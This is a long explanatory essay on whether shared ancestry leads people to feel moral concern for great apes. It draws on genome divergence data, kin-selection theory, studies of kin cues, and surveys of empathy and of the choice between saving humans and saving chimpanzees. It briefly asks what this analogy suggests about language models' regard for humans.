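# Does shared ancestry produce moral concern? Evidence from human treatment of great apes

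## What shared ancestry is and how it could affect moral concern

In everyday usage, the great apes are chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, though humans belong to the same biological family. Darwin and Huxley argued in the nineteenth century that humans and the African apes descend from recent common ancestors, and genetic research has since confirmed it. People have therefore had about 150 years to respond to the idea that apes are their relatives. The question is whether the kinship itself, or knowing about it, has led them to care about apes.

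The treatment of dogs makes it unclear whether shared ancestry produces moral concern. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived roughly six million years ago. The last common ancestor of humans and dogs lived about 92 million years ago, on the dates in *Ancient evolutionary origins of epigenetic regulation associated with posttraumatic stress disorder*. Yet in many countries people live with dogs as family members, and *Speciesism in everyday language* notes that people give dogs and cats unique protections and sometimes regard them as "like a person". Chimpanzees, meanwhile, have been kept in laboratories. HealthDay's *Scientists Map Chimpanzee Genome* reported that Clint, the male whose DNA was used for the first chimpanzee genome, was born in captivity and died at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in Atlanta.

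The question also comes up about language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, mostly written by humans, and then trained further to behave as their developers want. Some people expect these systems to see humans as relatives or parents and to care about them for that reason. Human treatment of apes is the closest real case of a powerful species dealing with animals it knows are its relatives.

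### The family tree

Biologists measure how closely two species are related by their divergence time, the time since their last common ancestor lived. The best current dates for the apes come from *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025), a study in the journal Nature that sequenced the DNA of six ape species almost from end to end. The table's dates for other mammals come from *Ancient evolutionary origins of epigenetic regulation associated with posttraumatic stress disorder*.

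| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee, bonobo | 5.5–6.3 |
| Gorilla | 10.6–10.9 |
| Orangutan | 18.2–19.6 |
| Rat, mouse | 83.3 |
| Dog, horse, cow | 92.0 |

Other studies put the chimpanzee split at 6.7 or 7.2 million years ago, but the order of the splits is the same. Chimpanzees and bonobos share a row because they are equally closely related to humans. *A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution* estimates that they separated from each other only about 1.7 million years ago, long after their shared line had split from the human one. The order of the splits also means that chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas, although most people would group chimpanzees with gorillas by appearance.

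All living things share an ancestor with humans. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, use a figure of about 1.5 billion years for the time since humans and plants diverged. Shared ancestry alone therefore cannot single out apes for concern, and any claim that it does must depend on how recently the shared ancestor lived.

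### What the 98.8 percent counts

People usually convey how close chimpanzees are to humans by saying that the two species share 98.8 percent of their DNA. The figure comes from *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005). The consortium aligned about 2.4 billion of the roughly 3 billion letters in the two genomes and found a different letter at 1.23 percent of the aligned positions. Some of these differences are variation among humans or among chimpanzees, and the consortium estimated that fixed differences between the species occur at 1.06 percent of positions at most.

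The count leaves out about five million insertions and deletions, which are stretches of DNA that one species has and the other lacks. The US genome institute's press release, NHGRI's *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005), gave a similarity of 96 percent, which is about what remains after subtracting these too.

How much a missing stretch of DNA should count as a difference between species is partly a matter of choice. *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), an article on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, gives an example with 60 letters of DNA. One letter differs, and one species has a run of nine letters that the other lacks. Counting each mutation once gives a difference of 2 in 60, or 3.3 percent, while counting every affected letter gives 10 in 60, or 16.7 percent.

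The 2025 genomes made the second way of counting possible almost everywhere, including in repetitive regions that earlier work had skipped. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another species, though they attributed some of this to the limits of alignment software. Humans and chimpanzees differ by 13 to 15 percent on this measure, which led to recent headlines about 85 percent similarity. Creationists took these as a refutation of the older figure, but The Panda's Thumb points out that by the same method chimpanzees differ among themselves by 8.8 percent and gorillas by up to 13.8 percent, so two gorillas can differ about as much as a human and a chimpanzee. The biologist Jerry Coyne adds in *Human and chimp genome comparison* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025) that both methods yield the same family tree.

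Neither percentage is much of a guide to how alike humans and chimpanzees are in mind or behavior. Geneticists in Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* explain that small changes in the DNA that switches genes on and off can have large effects on the body. If someone cares more about chimpanzees on hearing 98.8 percent than on hearing 85, the number is causing the extra concern, because the ape and its ancestry are the same in both cases.

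### Concern and status

Moral concern means giving weight to another being's interests for that being's own sake. A laboratory that keeps its chimpanzees healthy to keep its data reliable does not show moral concern by doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* recounts Kant's argument that people who mistreat animals may develop habits that lead them to mistreat humans. Someone who avoids cruelty to animals for that reason is not showing moral concern for the animals either.

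A being has moral status if its interests count morally, whether or not anyone respects that status. Concern is a fact about the person who has it, and people have often lacked concern for beings with moral status. For long stretches of history, people refused to recognize the full moral status of foreigners, women and racial minorities, who had it all along on almost any present-day view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes moral status from special relationships. A child's moral status gives any moral agent, even an intelligent Martian, a reason not to kill the child. The child's parent has a further reason because she is the parent. If kinship with apes gives humans a reason at all, it seems more like the parent's further reason. It would apply to humans but not to the Martian, and it would not raise the chimpanzee's moral status. Someone could therefore accept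 that humans owe apes something as relatives and still hold that a gorilla and a dog have the same moral status.

People can show moral concern in what they feel, what they judge to be right or what they do, without showing it in all three. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* describes the "meat paradox", in which people who eat meat can feel distress about harming animals. In one experiment it cites, people rated the moral status of cows lower after eating beef jerky, so their conduct seems to have changed their judgment. Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective* distinguishes the beings an individual cares about from those a society protects, and adds that neither set has a sharp boundary. Americans have a regard for bald eagles that they do not have for birds in general. A survey in which people rate chimpanzees highly therefore does not show what the same people would pay, vote for or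 tolerate.

### What ancestry could be doing

Shared ancestry might matter in itself, so that people care about apes because apes are kin and would still care if apes looked nothing like them. It is not obvious how this could work, since nobody can perceive an ancestor that died six million years ago. People can respond to such distant kinship only if they have learned that apes are relatives, or if they unconsciously interpret some outward sign as kinship.

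Shared ancestry might instead affect moral concern indirectly, through resemblance. Related animals inherit similar faces, hands and brains, and people may respond to those features rather than to descent itself. Descent would then explain why apes have these features, but an unrelated creature with the same features would prompt just as much concern.

A correlation between kinship and concern cannot separate these possibilities. Miralles and colleagues showed online raters pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species. They asked one group which one's feelings they could better understand and another group which one's life they would save. On both questions, the more recently a species had shared an ancestor with humans, the more often raters chose it. But the raters had only the photographs to go on, and the researchers attribute the pattern to visible human-like traits. They also note that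 the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, looks far more like a trout than like a person, yet is more closely related to people than to trout. Someone who cares by descent should therefore feel a little more for the coelacanth than for the trout, while someone who goes by looks has no reason to.

People also cite kinship as a reason to protect apes. In its genome paper, the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium hoped that describing "the few differences that separate the two species" would increase pressure to save great apes in the wild. Such an argument may persuade people, but it may also circulate for decades without moving anyone, or be used by people who already loved apes for their faces and wanted a more respectable reason. Its appearance in a speech or a court filing is therefore weak evidence that kinship caused the concern behind it.

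### How to tell the explanations apart

If ancestry itself matters, concern should be greater for animals whose lineage split from ours more recently, when the animals compared resemble humans equally, have equal mental capacities (abilities such as self-awareness, planning, language and complex emotion), are equally familiar and require equal sacrifice to care about. Concern should also rise when people learn of a kinship they did not know about.

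Few natural comparisons isolate the effect of ancestry, but some partly do. Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally related to humans, so ancestry cannot explain any difference in how people treat them. Dogs, horses and cows are also equally related to humans, yet people commonly keep dogs as pets and eat cows. Rats are more closely related to humans than dogs are, but people generally treat them worse. These comparisons don't rule out an effect of ancestry, because rats and dogs differ in many other ways, but they do suggest that other factors easily outweigh any such effect when the last common ancestor lived 80 or 90 million years ago. Kinship may matter only when it is close, in which case great apes are the best animals to study for its effect.

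Learning about shared ancestry is the better test because it changes what a person believes without changing the ape. However, someone who hears the 98.8 percent figure for genetic similarity learns that chimpanzees are related to people and also comes to think they are much like people, so either belief could cause a rise in concern.

A rival explanation, that concern depends on resemblance, predicts that people will care more about an animal the more human it looks, sounds and moves, whatever its descent. In *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, Ragusa (2025) suggests that ease of interpretation could explain this, since human brains read the faces and voices of mammals with little effort and people empathize more easily with animals they can read. The paper is a single-author narrative review, more useful as a source of hypotheses than as proof of them.

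If moral concern depends on mental capacities rather than shared ancestry, people should care more about any species once they believe it thinks and feels. Ragusa names octopuses as animals that attract more concern than their distance from humans would suggest. *Beliefs about animal emotions are associated with self-reported consumer behaviors* cites several studies in which people who credited animals with sentience, the capacity to feel, also had more positive attitudes and intentions toward them.

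If group membership explains moral concern, concern should fall steeply outside the human species, and apes should gain little from being closely related to humans. Giving a being more or less weight because of its species alone is called speciesism, a term used here descriptively. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people grant humans greater protection even when the animals have higher cognitive capacities than the humans, which is hard to explain by differences in minds alone. Still, both factors can operate together. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025) asked 472 people in three studies about torturing and killing humans and animals. Beliefs about the victim's mind explained part of the answers. A preference for human lives explained a further part, though it mattered less when the harm was suffering than when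 it was death. The remaining question is whether shared ancestry affects moral concern beyond the effects of perceived minds and species membership.

If moral concern comes from the familiarity of living together, people should feel more concern for a chimpanzee raised in a human home than for one living in a forest, although both are equally related to humans.

If moral concern depends on what people must give up, it should shrink when caring about an animal requires a large sacrifice and recover when an easy substitute becomes available. The beef eaters who gave the cow lower ratings fit that pattern. With apes, the effects of sacrifice and kinship are hard to separate. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium called chimpanzees "especially suited to teach us about ourselves" and pointed to similarities and differences between humans and chimpanzees in several major diseases. The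 more an animal's body resembles a human one, the more medical researchers can hope to learn from it, so the shared ancestry that gives people a reason to spare chimpanzees also means they give up more by sparing them.

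## Kin altruism, resemblance and empathy for other species

People lend money to a brother that they would not lend to a neighbor. Biologists explain much of this favoritism by kin selection, a theory that W. D. Hamilton set out in 1964. According to the theory, natural selection can favor a gene that makes its carriers help their relatives, because relatives often carry the same gene. The arithmetic behind the theory shows that an evolved disposition to care for relatives does not imply even a little inherited care for apes, although apes are also our relatives.

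### Hamilton's rule

In biology, an act is altruistic if it lowers the actor's own expected number of offspring and raises someone else's. Motives do not come into it, so a worker bee counts as an altruist whether or not it feels anything. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene that causes altruistic acts will spread if

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the actor gives up, and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. Relatedness, r, is how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the actor's gene. It is 0.5 for full siblings and for parent and child, 0.25 for half-siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. A gene for helping full siblings therefore spreads if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up. For a first cousin, the gain must be more than eight.

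The theory has had prominent opponents. In Prospect's *The descent of Edward Wilson*, Richard Dawkins complains that Wilson, whose knowledge of social insects he considers unrivaled, had abandoned kin selection for group selection. Frank (2013) attributes much of the argument over kin selection to its vocabulary, which biologists kept using as the ideas behind it broadened. "Relatedness," for example, misleadingly sounds like a measure of how much DNA two individuals share.

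### Why a high share of common DNA does not count

Take a gene with two versions, one that makes its carriers help others and one that does not, and suppose for simplicity that each individual has a single copy. Let the helping version have a frequency of 0.99, so that 99 individuals in 100 carry it. If one carrier has a full sibling, there is an even chance that both inherited the same parental copy, in which case the sibling is certainly a carrier too. Otherwise the sibling's copy is as good as a random draw from the population, with a 0.99 chance of being the helping version. The sibling's overall chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.995. Relatedness compares this with the population average:

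r = (0.995 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99) = 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5

The numerator is how far the sibling's chance of carrying the gene exceeds the average, and the denominator is the most by which anyone's chance could exceed it. A stranger has a 0.99 chance of carrying the gene, which is the average, so a stranger's r is 0. The sibling's r is still 0.5 when the gene is rare. At a frequency of 0.01, a carrier's sibling has a 0.505 chance of carrying it, and (0.505 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 0.5.

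The average is subtracted because a gene becomes more common only if its carriers have more offspring than non-carriers do. Helping random strangers does not achieve this, even if each stranger is 99 percent likely to carry the helping gene. Suppose each carrier gives up c to help one random stranger. Carriers and non-carriers have the same 0.99 chance of being helped, so both gain 0.99b on average, but only carriers lose c. A larger b gives carriers no advantage, because non-carriers gain just as much.

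Now suppose each carrier helps a sibling instead. A carrier's sibling is also a carrier with probability 0.995, but a non-carrier's sibling is a carrier with probability only 0.495, because it can be one only through the random draw. Carriers gain 0.995b and lose c, while non-carriers gain 0.495b. The difference is 0.5b − c, which is positive exactly when Hamilton's rule holds.

"Twelve misunderstandings of kin selection" (Dawkins, 1979) argues that selection does not favor kindness to a whole species just because its members share most of their genes. Dawkins was responding to the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn, who had argued that supposedly unrelated people share more than 99 percent of their genes and had cited an early estimate that even humans and chimpanzees share 99 percent. Dawkins imagined a population of universal altruists in which a mutant helped only its close relatives. The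 mutant would receive everyone's help but give its own mostly to individuals likely to carry the same mutation, so the mutation would spread. A universal altruist born among kin altruists would give most of its help to individuals of the other type, so its trait would not spread. The 99 percent of genes that everyone shares does not affect either outcome.

For the same reason, the 98.8 percent figure for chimpanzees gives no basis for kin altruism toward them. Nearly all of the DNA that a person shares with a chimpanzee is also shared with every other human, so it gives no human gene an advantage over other versions of that gene. Chimpanzees also do not breed with humans. Someone who helps a chimpanzee raise more young adds nothing to the next generation of humans, so the helper bears c while b, measured in copies of human genes, is zero. A gene for making sacrifices for chimpanzees would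 decline whether the two species shared 98.8 percent of their DNA or 85 percent.

Helping another species can still benefit the helper if the other species gives something back, as a hunting dog does. But that benefit comes from the exchange, so a distant relative can provide it as well as a close one. The main evidence on feelings toward different species is a photograph survey by Miralles and colleagues. They call altruism toward other organisms "enigmatic from an evolutionary perspective", given that many of them are competitors, predators or food.

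Hamilton's rule is compatible with people caring about apes. It concerns which dispositions spread, and a disposition that spread because it helped human relatives may also respond to other beings. Whether it responds to apes depends on how people recognize their relatives.

### How people recognize their relatives

People cannot see genes, so they rely on kin cues, perceptible signs that accompanied relatedness often enough in the past for natural selection to produce a response to them. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, tested two such cues in studies with more than 600 participants. One was having seen one's mother care for a newborn sibling, which only an older sibling can have done. The other was how long the siblings had lived together before adulthood.

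Participants reported how often they helped a particular sibling and how strongly they felt moved to do so. They also rated how disgusting they found the thought of sex with that sibling and how wrong they considered incest between other siblings. The researchers asked about sex because the children of close relatives are at higher risk of inherited disorders, so an evolved system for detecting kin should affect sexual feelings as well as generosity.

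Younger siblings, who could not have seen the older one as a newborn, were more generous and more averse to incest the longer the two had lived together. Among older siblings, having seen their mother care for the younger one correlated more strongly with helping that sibling (0.32) than time in the same home did (0.24). The correlation with time fell to 0.04 once the researchers took the mother's care into account. The studies are correlational, and the researchers acknowledge that an unidentified cue, closely tied to the mother's care and time lived together, could be responsible.

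Time in the same home also predicted feelings better than participants' conscious beliefs about their genetic relationship. It predicted helping and sexual aversion even toward step-siblings and adoptive siblings, whom participants did not believe to be genetic relatives. If people's kin feelings respond so weakly to beliefs about whether someone is their genetic sibling, reading about a common ancestor from six million years ago seems unlikely to evoke those feelings much.

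Facial resemblance may be another cue. McMaster University's *Facing the truth* describes a 2002 experiment in which the psychologist Lisa DeBruine had students play a game with partners whose faces they could see, some of which she had blended with the student's own. Students trusted their partner more than two-thirds of the time when the face resembled their own, but only half the time when it looked unfamiliar. Other students, who saw the same faces but whose own features were not blended into them, showed no such difference. DeBruine also tested blends with celebrities' faces and found that familiarity alone was not enough to produce the effect.

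*Trustworthy not lustworthy*, a 2005 follow-up from the University of Aberdeen, found that students again trusted the lookalikes but found them less appealing for a one-night stand or other short-term relationship. None had noticed that the pictures contained their own features. These results fit a kin cue better than a general liking for familiar faces, which should also have made the lookalikes more attractive. Still, the evidence that people use facial resemblance as a kin cue is weaker than the evidence that they use growing up together. Studies of whether adults are more willing to help children who look like them have given inconsistent results, and a facial cue would add much only where it was unclear who a child's father was.

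DeBruine's participants responded to differences among human faces, specifically to a partner who looked more like them than other partners did. This doesn't show that an ape's human-like face works as a weak family resemblance, because a chimpanzee looks less like any given person than almost any human stranger does. If the mind judges resemblance against the average human face, much as r measures genetic similarity against the population average, an ape's face would not signal kinship.

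The cues that normally identify kin can also make unrelated individuals seem like kin. Unrelated children who grow up together are less likely to marry each other, as Lieberman and colleagues note, presumably because living together makes them feel like siblings. Other animals make similar mistakes. Miralles and colleagues cite wild capuchin monkeys that adopted a marmoset, which belongs to another genus, and terns that raised a gull chick. Cuckoos rely on this sort of error to get other birds to raise their young.

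A pet dog provides several of the same kinship cues. It arrives young, lives in the home for years, and depends on the family for food. Many dogs also have a large forehead, low-set eyes and a short muzzle. *Influence of phylogenetic proximity on children's empathy towards other species* (Dollion, Miralles and colleagues, 2025) links such infant-like features to stronger empathy and care. Ragusa adds that dogs and people share the hormone system behind bonding, including oxytocin, and that it strengthens affection between them. The sibling research did not test whether pets engage the kin system, so the idea that they do is conjecture. If they do, the system favors pet dogs over wild chimpanzees, the reverse of what ancestry would predict.

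### The survey of 52 species

Resemblance is a more promising explanation of how shared ancestry could lead to moral concern, since an ape's human-like features may arouse some of the feeling that people have for one another. In the photograph survey by Miralles and colleagues, raters favored species more closely related to humans.

The survey ran online in November and December 2018. It drew 3,509 participants, and the researchers analyzed the responses of 2,347 European adults who had answered consistently. Each saw 22 pairs of photographs. The species included 47 animals (humans among them), four plants and a fungus, with four photographs of each. The researchers left out domestic animals, because breeders have shaped them to human taste, and avoided animals popular in the media, using a beluga, for example, instead of the bottlenose dolphin.

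The empathy scores come from 1,134 raters who chose which of two species' feelings they could better understand, and the compassion scores come from 1,213 raters who chose which of two species' lives to save. A species' score is the share of its pairs in which raters chose it.

Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and compassion scores from 0.08 to 0.79. Across the 52 species, the two had a correlation of 0.868, so variation in empathy statistically accounts for about three quarters of the variation in compassion.

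Compassion was less closely linked to divergence time than empathy was, and it declined more slowly. It also depended more on the rater's own views and habits, such as diet. These differences matter because the compassion question is much closer to moral concern. A person can find a chimpanzee easy to read without giving any weight to its interests. Several raters told the researchers that choosing which animal to save had made them uncomfortable.

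The researchers estimated that empathy scores stopped falling at a distance of about 611 million years and compassion scores at about 565 million, with wide margins of error (518 to 703 and 413 to 797). The boundary may lie between vertebrates with jaws and everything more distant, or between animals that have a head and two matching sides and organisms such as jellyfish, plants and fungi. Raters seem to have been about equally indifferent to everything past the boundary.

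Among the exceptions, the oak received far more compassion than its empathy score would suggest, and the tick received far less, well below the other species with low empathy scores. Dislike of parasites might explain the tick's result, but the great white shark, which is also dangerous, received a fairly high amount of compassion. The oak and the shark are both large, and earlier research had found that people favor large animals. Faunalytics' *Love Thy Phylogenetic Neighbor?*, a summary for animal advocates, names the beluga as another species that received more compassion than its ancestry predicts.

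### Where the apes and humans came

The great ape scores appear in a later paper, Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond (2022), *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings*, which used the same photographs to compare autistic adults with the original empathy group. The original group's scores are below, beside the divergence times from the ape genomes.

| Species | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago) | Empathy score |
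|---|---|---|
| Orangutan | 18.2–19.6 | 0.91 |
| Gorilla | 10.6–10.9 | 0.89 |
| Human | – | 0.87 |
| Chimpanzee | 5.5–6.3 | 0.86 |

Raters felt they understood orangutans best and chimpanzees least of the three apes, the reverse of how closely the three are related to humans. The orangutan's lead over humans was statistically significant, and its lead over chimpanzees was slightly larger. I would be wary of relying much on this result, because each species had only four photographs and one expressive orangutan could account for the gap. But it does not support the idea that people empathize more with apes that are more closely related to them.

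The survey was unlikely to detect such an effect anyway. For species that diverged from humans recently, the fitted curve drops by about 0.0012 per million years. It therefore predicts a gap of one or two percentage points between chimpanzees and orangutans, and about ten between chimpanzees and dogs. Most of the large overall decline comes from comparing mammals with frogs, snails and cacti.

Another strange result is that humans did not come first. When a human appeared beside another primate, 69.4 percent of raters in the original group said they understood the human better, compared with 76.2 percent for mammals in general. A few raters seem to have consistently preferred other species, which lowered the human score. Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond calculate that removing 12 of them would have made the difference between humans and orangutans statistically insignificant. They also suspect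 that something about the four human portraits may have affected the result.

Among the 202 autistic adults, empathy for other species also declined with distance from humans. But when the choice was between a human and another primate, 78.3 percent said they understood the other primate better. The participants reported their own diagnoses, and most had Asperger's syndrome, so they do not represent all autistic people. Even so, if the decline came from sensing kinship, this group should also have ranked humans highest. The researchers suggest that human expressions are harder to interpret because people disguise what they feel, while animals' expressions are more direct. If they are right, the empathy question measures how easy a face seems to read.

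An Effective Altruism Forum commentary on the 2019 survey points out that choosing one animal over another does not show how much more someone cares about it, and that the real differences could span several orders of magnitude. A species chosen in nine pairs out of ten may matter to most raters a thousand times as much as its rivals, or only slightly more. The raters were also all European. Miralles and colleagues say that people from other kinds of society, such as hunter-gatherers and herders, would need to take part before anyone could call the pattern human nature.

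### Children show a weaker pattern

If people are born with a feeling for their closer relatives, it should be visible early in life. Dollion and colleagues gave a version of the empathy test to 308 French children aged 5 to 12, using 35 species from humans to sea squirts. The children watched short clips of dogs reuniting with their owners, to learn what understanding an animal's emotions meant, and then chose one photograph from each of 18 pairs.

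The children also felt better able to understand species more closely related to humans. Scores ranged from 0.078 to 0.759, with humans highest. The pattern was weaker than in adults, but stronger in older children than in younger ones. Having animals at home, the child's sex, number of siblings and empathy toward other children made no detectable difference to it.

The effect of age is hard to explain by resemblance alone. The perception-action model, which the researchers discuss, holds that seeing another being's emotion activates the observer's own representation of that emotion, and that this works better the more alike the two are. But a twelve-year-old does not look more like a gorilla than a six-year-old does. Innate kin feeling does not easily explain the effect either, since a child's ancestry does not change with age.

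The researchers offer two explanations. Children may learn through experience that they can read mammals but often fail to read fish. Or they may become specialists in human signals, and so respond more strongly to whatever looks human. Infants specialize in a similar way in their first year, getting better at telling human faces apart and worse at telling monkey faces apart. The second explanation would also fit the finding in Caviola, Wilks and colleagues' *Becoming speciesist* that children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do.

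The gap between adults and children was widest for pairs that included a non-human primate. Some of the adults' stronger response to primates might come from the belief that apes and monkeys are their relatives. Adults are more likely than young children to have heard this, and they can apply it when they recognize a chimpanzee in a photograph. The test could not rule out this explanation because the study did not ask participants what they knew about evolution.

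### Separating ancestry from resemblance

In all these results, the species that diverged from humans more recently also look more like us. Miralles and colleagues, who favor resemblance as the explanation, use divergence time as a rough proxy for the number of visible traits a species shares with humans. They suggest that these traits, which they call "anthropomorphic stimuli", trigger responses that people normally have to one another. Other things also vary with divergence time, including the number of neurons, which the Effective Altruism Forum commentary mentions.

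The survey includes a few species whose appearance does not match how closely they are related to humans. Sea squirts and sea urchins are more closely related to humans than insects and snails are, but an adult sea squirt looks like a small bag fixed to a rock, and a sea urchin has no visible head. Both got empathy scores as low as those of jellyfish and plants. Scallops scored equally low, although they are exactly as distant from humans as the snail and the cuttlefish. These comparisons favor resemblance over ancestry as the explanation for empathy, at least among animals so distantly related to humans that nobody feels much kinship with them.

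Leaving out domestic animals probably made ancestry look more important than it is. Concern for dogs and cats differs most from what shared ancestry would predict, so a survey that included them would likely have found a weaker correlation. There were good reasons to exclude them, but the published correlation applies only to feelings about wild species.

In a better survey, a separate group of people would first rate how human each species looks. Researchers could then choose species whose appearance differs as much as possible from what their ancestry would predict, and estimate the effect of each factor while holding the other constant. They would need similar ratings of intelligence, size and familiarity. The existing photographs of the 52 species could be reused, but resemblance and ancestry may be too closely correlated in that set to estimate their effects separately.

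Even the better survey would not show whether ancestry or resemblance produces concern for great apes, because no distantly related species has such a human-like face and hands. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to invent animals. They could show some participants a picture of an unfamiliar ape-like creature and others a picture of a very different one, then tell half of each group that the animal is a close relative of humans and the other half that it is a distant one. Everyone would get the same description of its behavior and intelligence, then decide how much real money to give to protect animals like it.

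If people respond to resemblance, the picture should affect donations and the statement about ancestry should not. If they respond to ancestry, they should give more for the supposed relative even when it looks nothing like them. Experiments that tell people about their kinship with real apes come closest to this design so far. An effect of the statement would not show that people have an inherited sense of kinship, however, because the effect would come from their beliefs about relatives.

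## How people rank humans, apes and dogs

The photograph surveys let people judge animals only by how they looked. The psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues have instead described animals in words. Most people still choose to save a human over a chimpanzee, even when the chimpanzee is described as having an equal or better mind.

### A human or an equally intelligent chimpanzee

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, ran two experiments of this kind with Americans recruited online. In the first, 250 people read about scientists studying how chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans solve puzzles. Some of the humans and some of the chimpanzees had lower mental capacities, meaning they acted mostly on impulse, were not self-aware and could not plan. Others had higher capacities, including some language, basic plans for the future, a basic sense of right and wrong, and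 feelings such as grief and guilt. The experimenters told participants that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all the humans and chimpanzees could suffer equally.

Participants then considered a case in which two individuals had a fatal disease and there was medicine for only one. They said which of the two they should save, or that either choice was equally right.

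The second experiment had 253 participants and covered a wider range of minds: animal level, typical human level and a level above that. Participants first read about research on enhancing human minds and the possibility of using the same technology on chimpanzees, so that this range would seem less outlandish.

| Experiment | Who had greater capacities | Save the human | Either | Save the chimpanzee |
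|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| First | Neither (both lower) | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| First | Neither (both higher) | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| First | Chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Second | Human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Second | Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Second | Chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Mental capacities clearly affected people's choices. In the second experiment, when the chimpanzee had the better mind, support for saving the human fell from 85 to 53.3 percent, which is not a statistically significant majority. But if people valued humans only for their minds, most should have chosen the chimpanzee, and only 28.9 percent did.

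Participants also cared more about intelligence in chimpanzees than in humans. In the first experiment, 48 percent would save the patient with higher capacities when both patients were chimpanzees, compared with 32.4 percent when both were human.

Some participants may not have believed the researchers' descriptions of the minds. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 41 people who rated a chimpanzee's capacities at least five points out of 100 lower than those of a human at the same level. Some of these people may have rated chimpanzees lower to justify preferring humans. If so, excluding them makes the public look fairer to chimpanzees than it is. The pattern was the same when the researchers included everyone. Participants who passed the check could still have imagined that the human had a grieving family, or some ability the description left out. A hypothetical choice in an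 online survey that pays less than a dollar may also not match what people would do with a real patient.

Even if sincere, the answers don't settle whether kinship matters, because the human is also the participant's closer relative. Someone who ranked all living things by relatedness would save the human too. To separate species membership from relatedness, the experiment would have to include a being unrelated to humans.

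### Monkeys and aliens

Some philosophers argue that a severely disabled human has full moral status because humans typically have advanced minds. In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues tested whether ordinary people also judge individuals by what is typical of their species. They invented an extraterrestrial species, the Atlans, and told some participants that typical Atlans are as intelligent as humans and others that typical Atlans have basic minds. A third group read about monkeys instead. All 559 participants then chose whether to help a human or a nonhuman, each of which could have a basic or an advanced mind.

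The typical intelligence of the Atlans' species made no significant difference. Of the participants, 55.1 percent favored the human over Atlans from the intelligent species, 60.2 percent over Atlans from the less intelligent species, and 85.3 percent over monkeys.

People treated a monkey worse than an equally intelligent Atlan, a member of an extraterrestrial species. Monkeys share ancestors with humans and Atlans presumably do not, so the result suggests that relatedness counts for little beyond the species boundary.

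The researchers had not expected this result, so they tested it again with 249 new participants. Of these, 81.8 percent would help a human over a monkey, and 63.3 percent would help a human over an Atlan. The gap was similar when the only way to help the human was to harm the other being: 57 percent would harm the monkey and 35.1 percent the Atlan. Participants rated typical monkeys and typical Atlans as about equally intelligent and equally similar to humans, so neither belief explains the gap, but they were much more inclined to call the monkey an animal.

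Caviola and colleagues suggest that some people are biased against animals simply because they are animals. They call the evidence exploratory, since participants may find a clever monkey harder to imagine than a clever alien, or may feel a special obligation toward extraterrestrials. If the bias is real, it would also apply to apes, because most people think of a chimpanzee mainly as an animal and less, if at all, as a relative.

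### Should a chimpanzee put chimpanzees first?

People who put humans first could be following either of two principles. According to species-relativism, every being should put its own species first, much as all parents may put their own children first. Under species-absolutism, humans matter most no matter who is judging, so even a chimpanzee ought to save a human over another chimpanzee. A duty to one's relatives is closer to species-relativism, because it binds only those who are related.

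Caviola and colleagues separated the two views by varying who did the rescuing. They told 394 participants that an accident had trapped some chimpanzees and some cognitively impaired humans of similar ability inside a research facility. Only one individual could bring food, and that individual had to choose which group to feed. The rescuer was a human for some participants and a chimpanzee for others.

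When participants had to pick one group, 79 percent said a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60 percent said a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. The two figures would be about the same if everyone were a species-relativist, and the second would be close to zero if everyone were a species-absolutist. On a second scale, which let participants say that both choices were equally right, the average answer for the chimpanzee rescuer was close to the midpoint. The researchers excluded 109 people, many of whom had misunderstood the question, but including them did not change the pattern.

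The researchers then replaced the chimpanzees with Atlans and a second alien species, the Bredlans, all with minds as advanced as human ones. Among the 214 participants, 55.8 percent of those given a human rescuer said it should save a human over an Atlan, while 40.1 percent of those given an Atlan rescuer said it should save an Atlan over a human. When an Atlan had to choose between a human and a Bredlan, 71.8 percent thought it should flip a coin, 18.2 percent thought it should save the human and 10 percent the Bredlan. Few people, then, think that everyone in the universe should put humans first, at least when the alternative is equally intelligent, and religious participants were no more likely to think so than others.

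When a human rescuer had to choose between an Atlan and a Bredlan, 95.2 percent of participants favored flipping a coin. *Humans first* did not include a choice between a chimpanzee and an equally intelligent dog, which would be a better test of whether kinship matters. If people see loyalty to their species as part of a wider loyalty to relatives, they should tell a human to save the chimpanzee but tell an Atlan, which is related to neither animal, to flip a coin.

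### Dogs before chimpanzees

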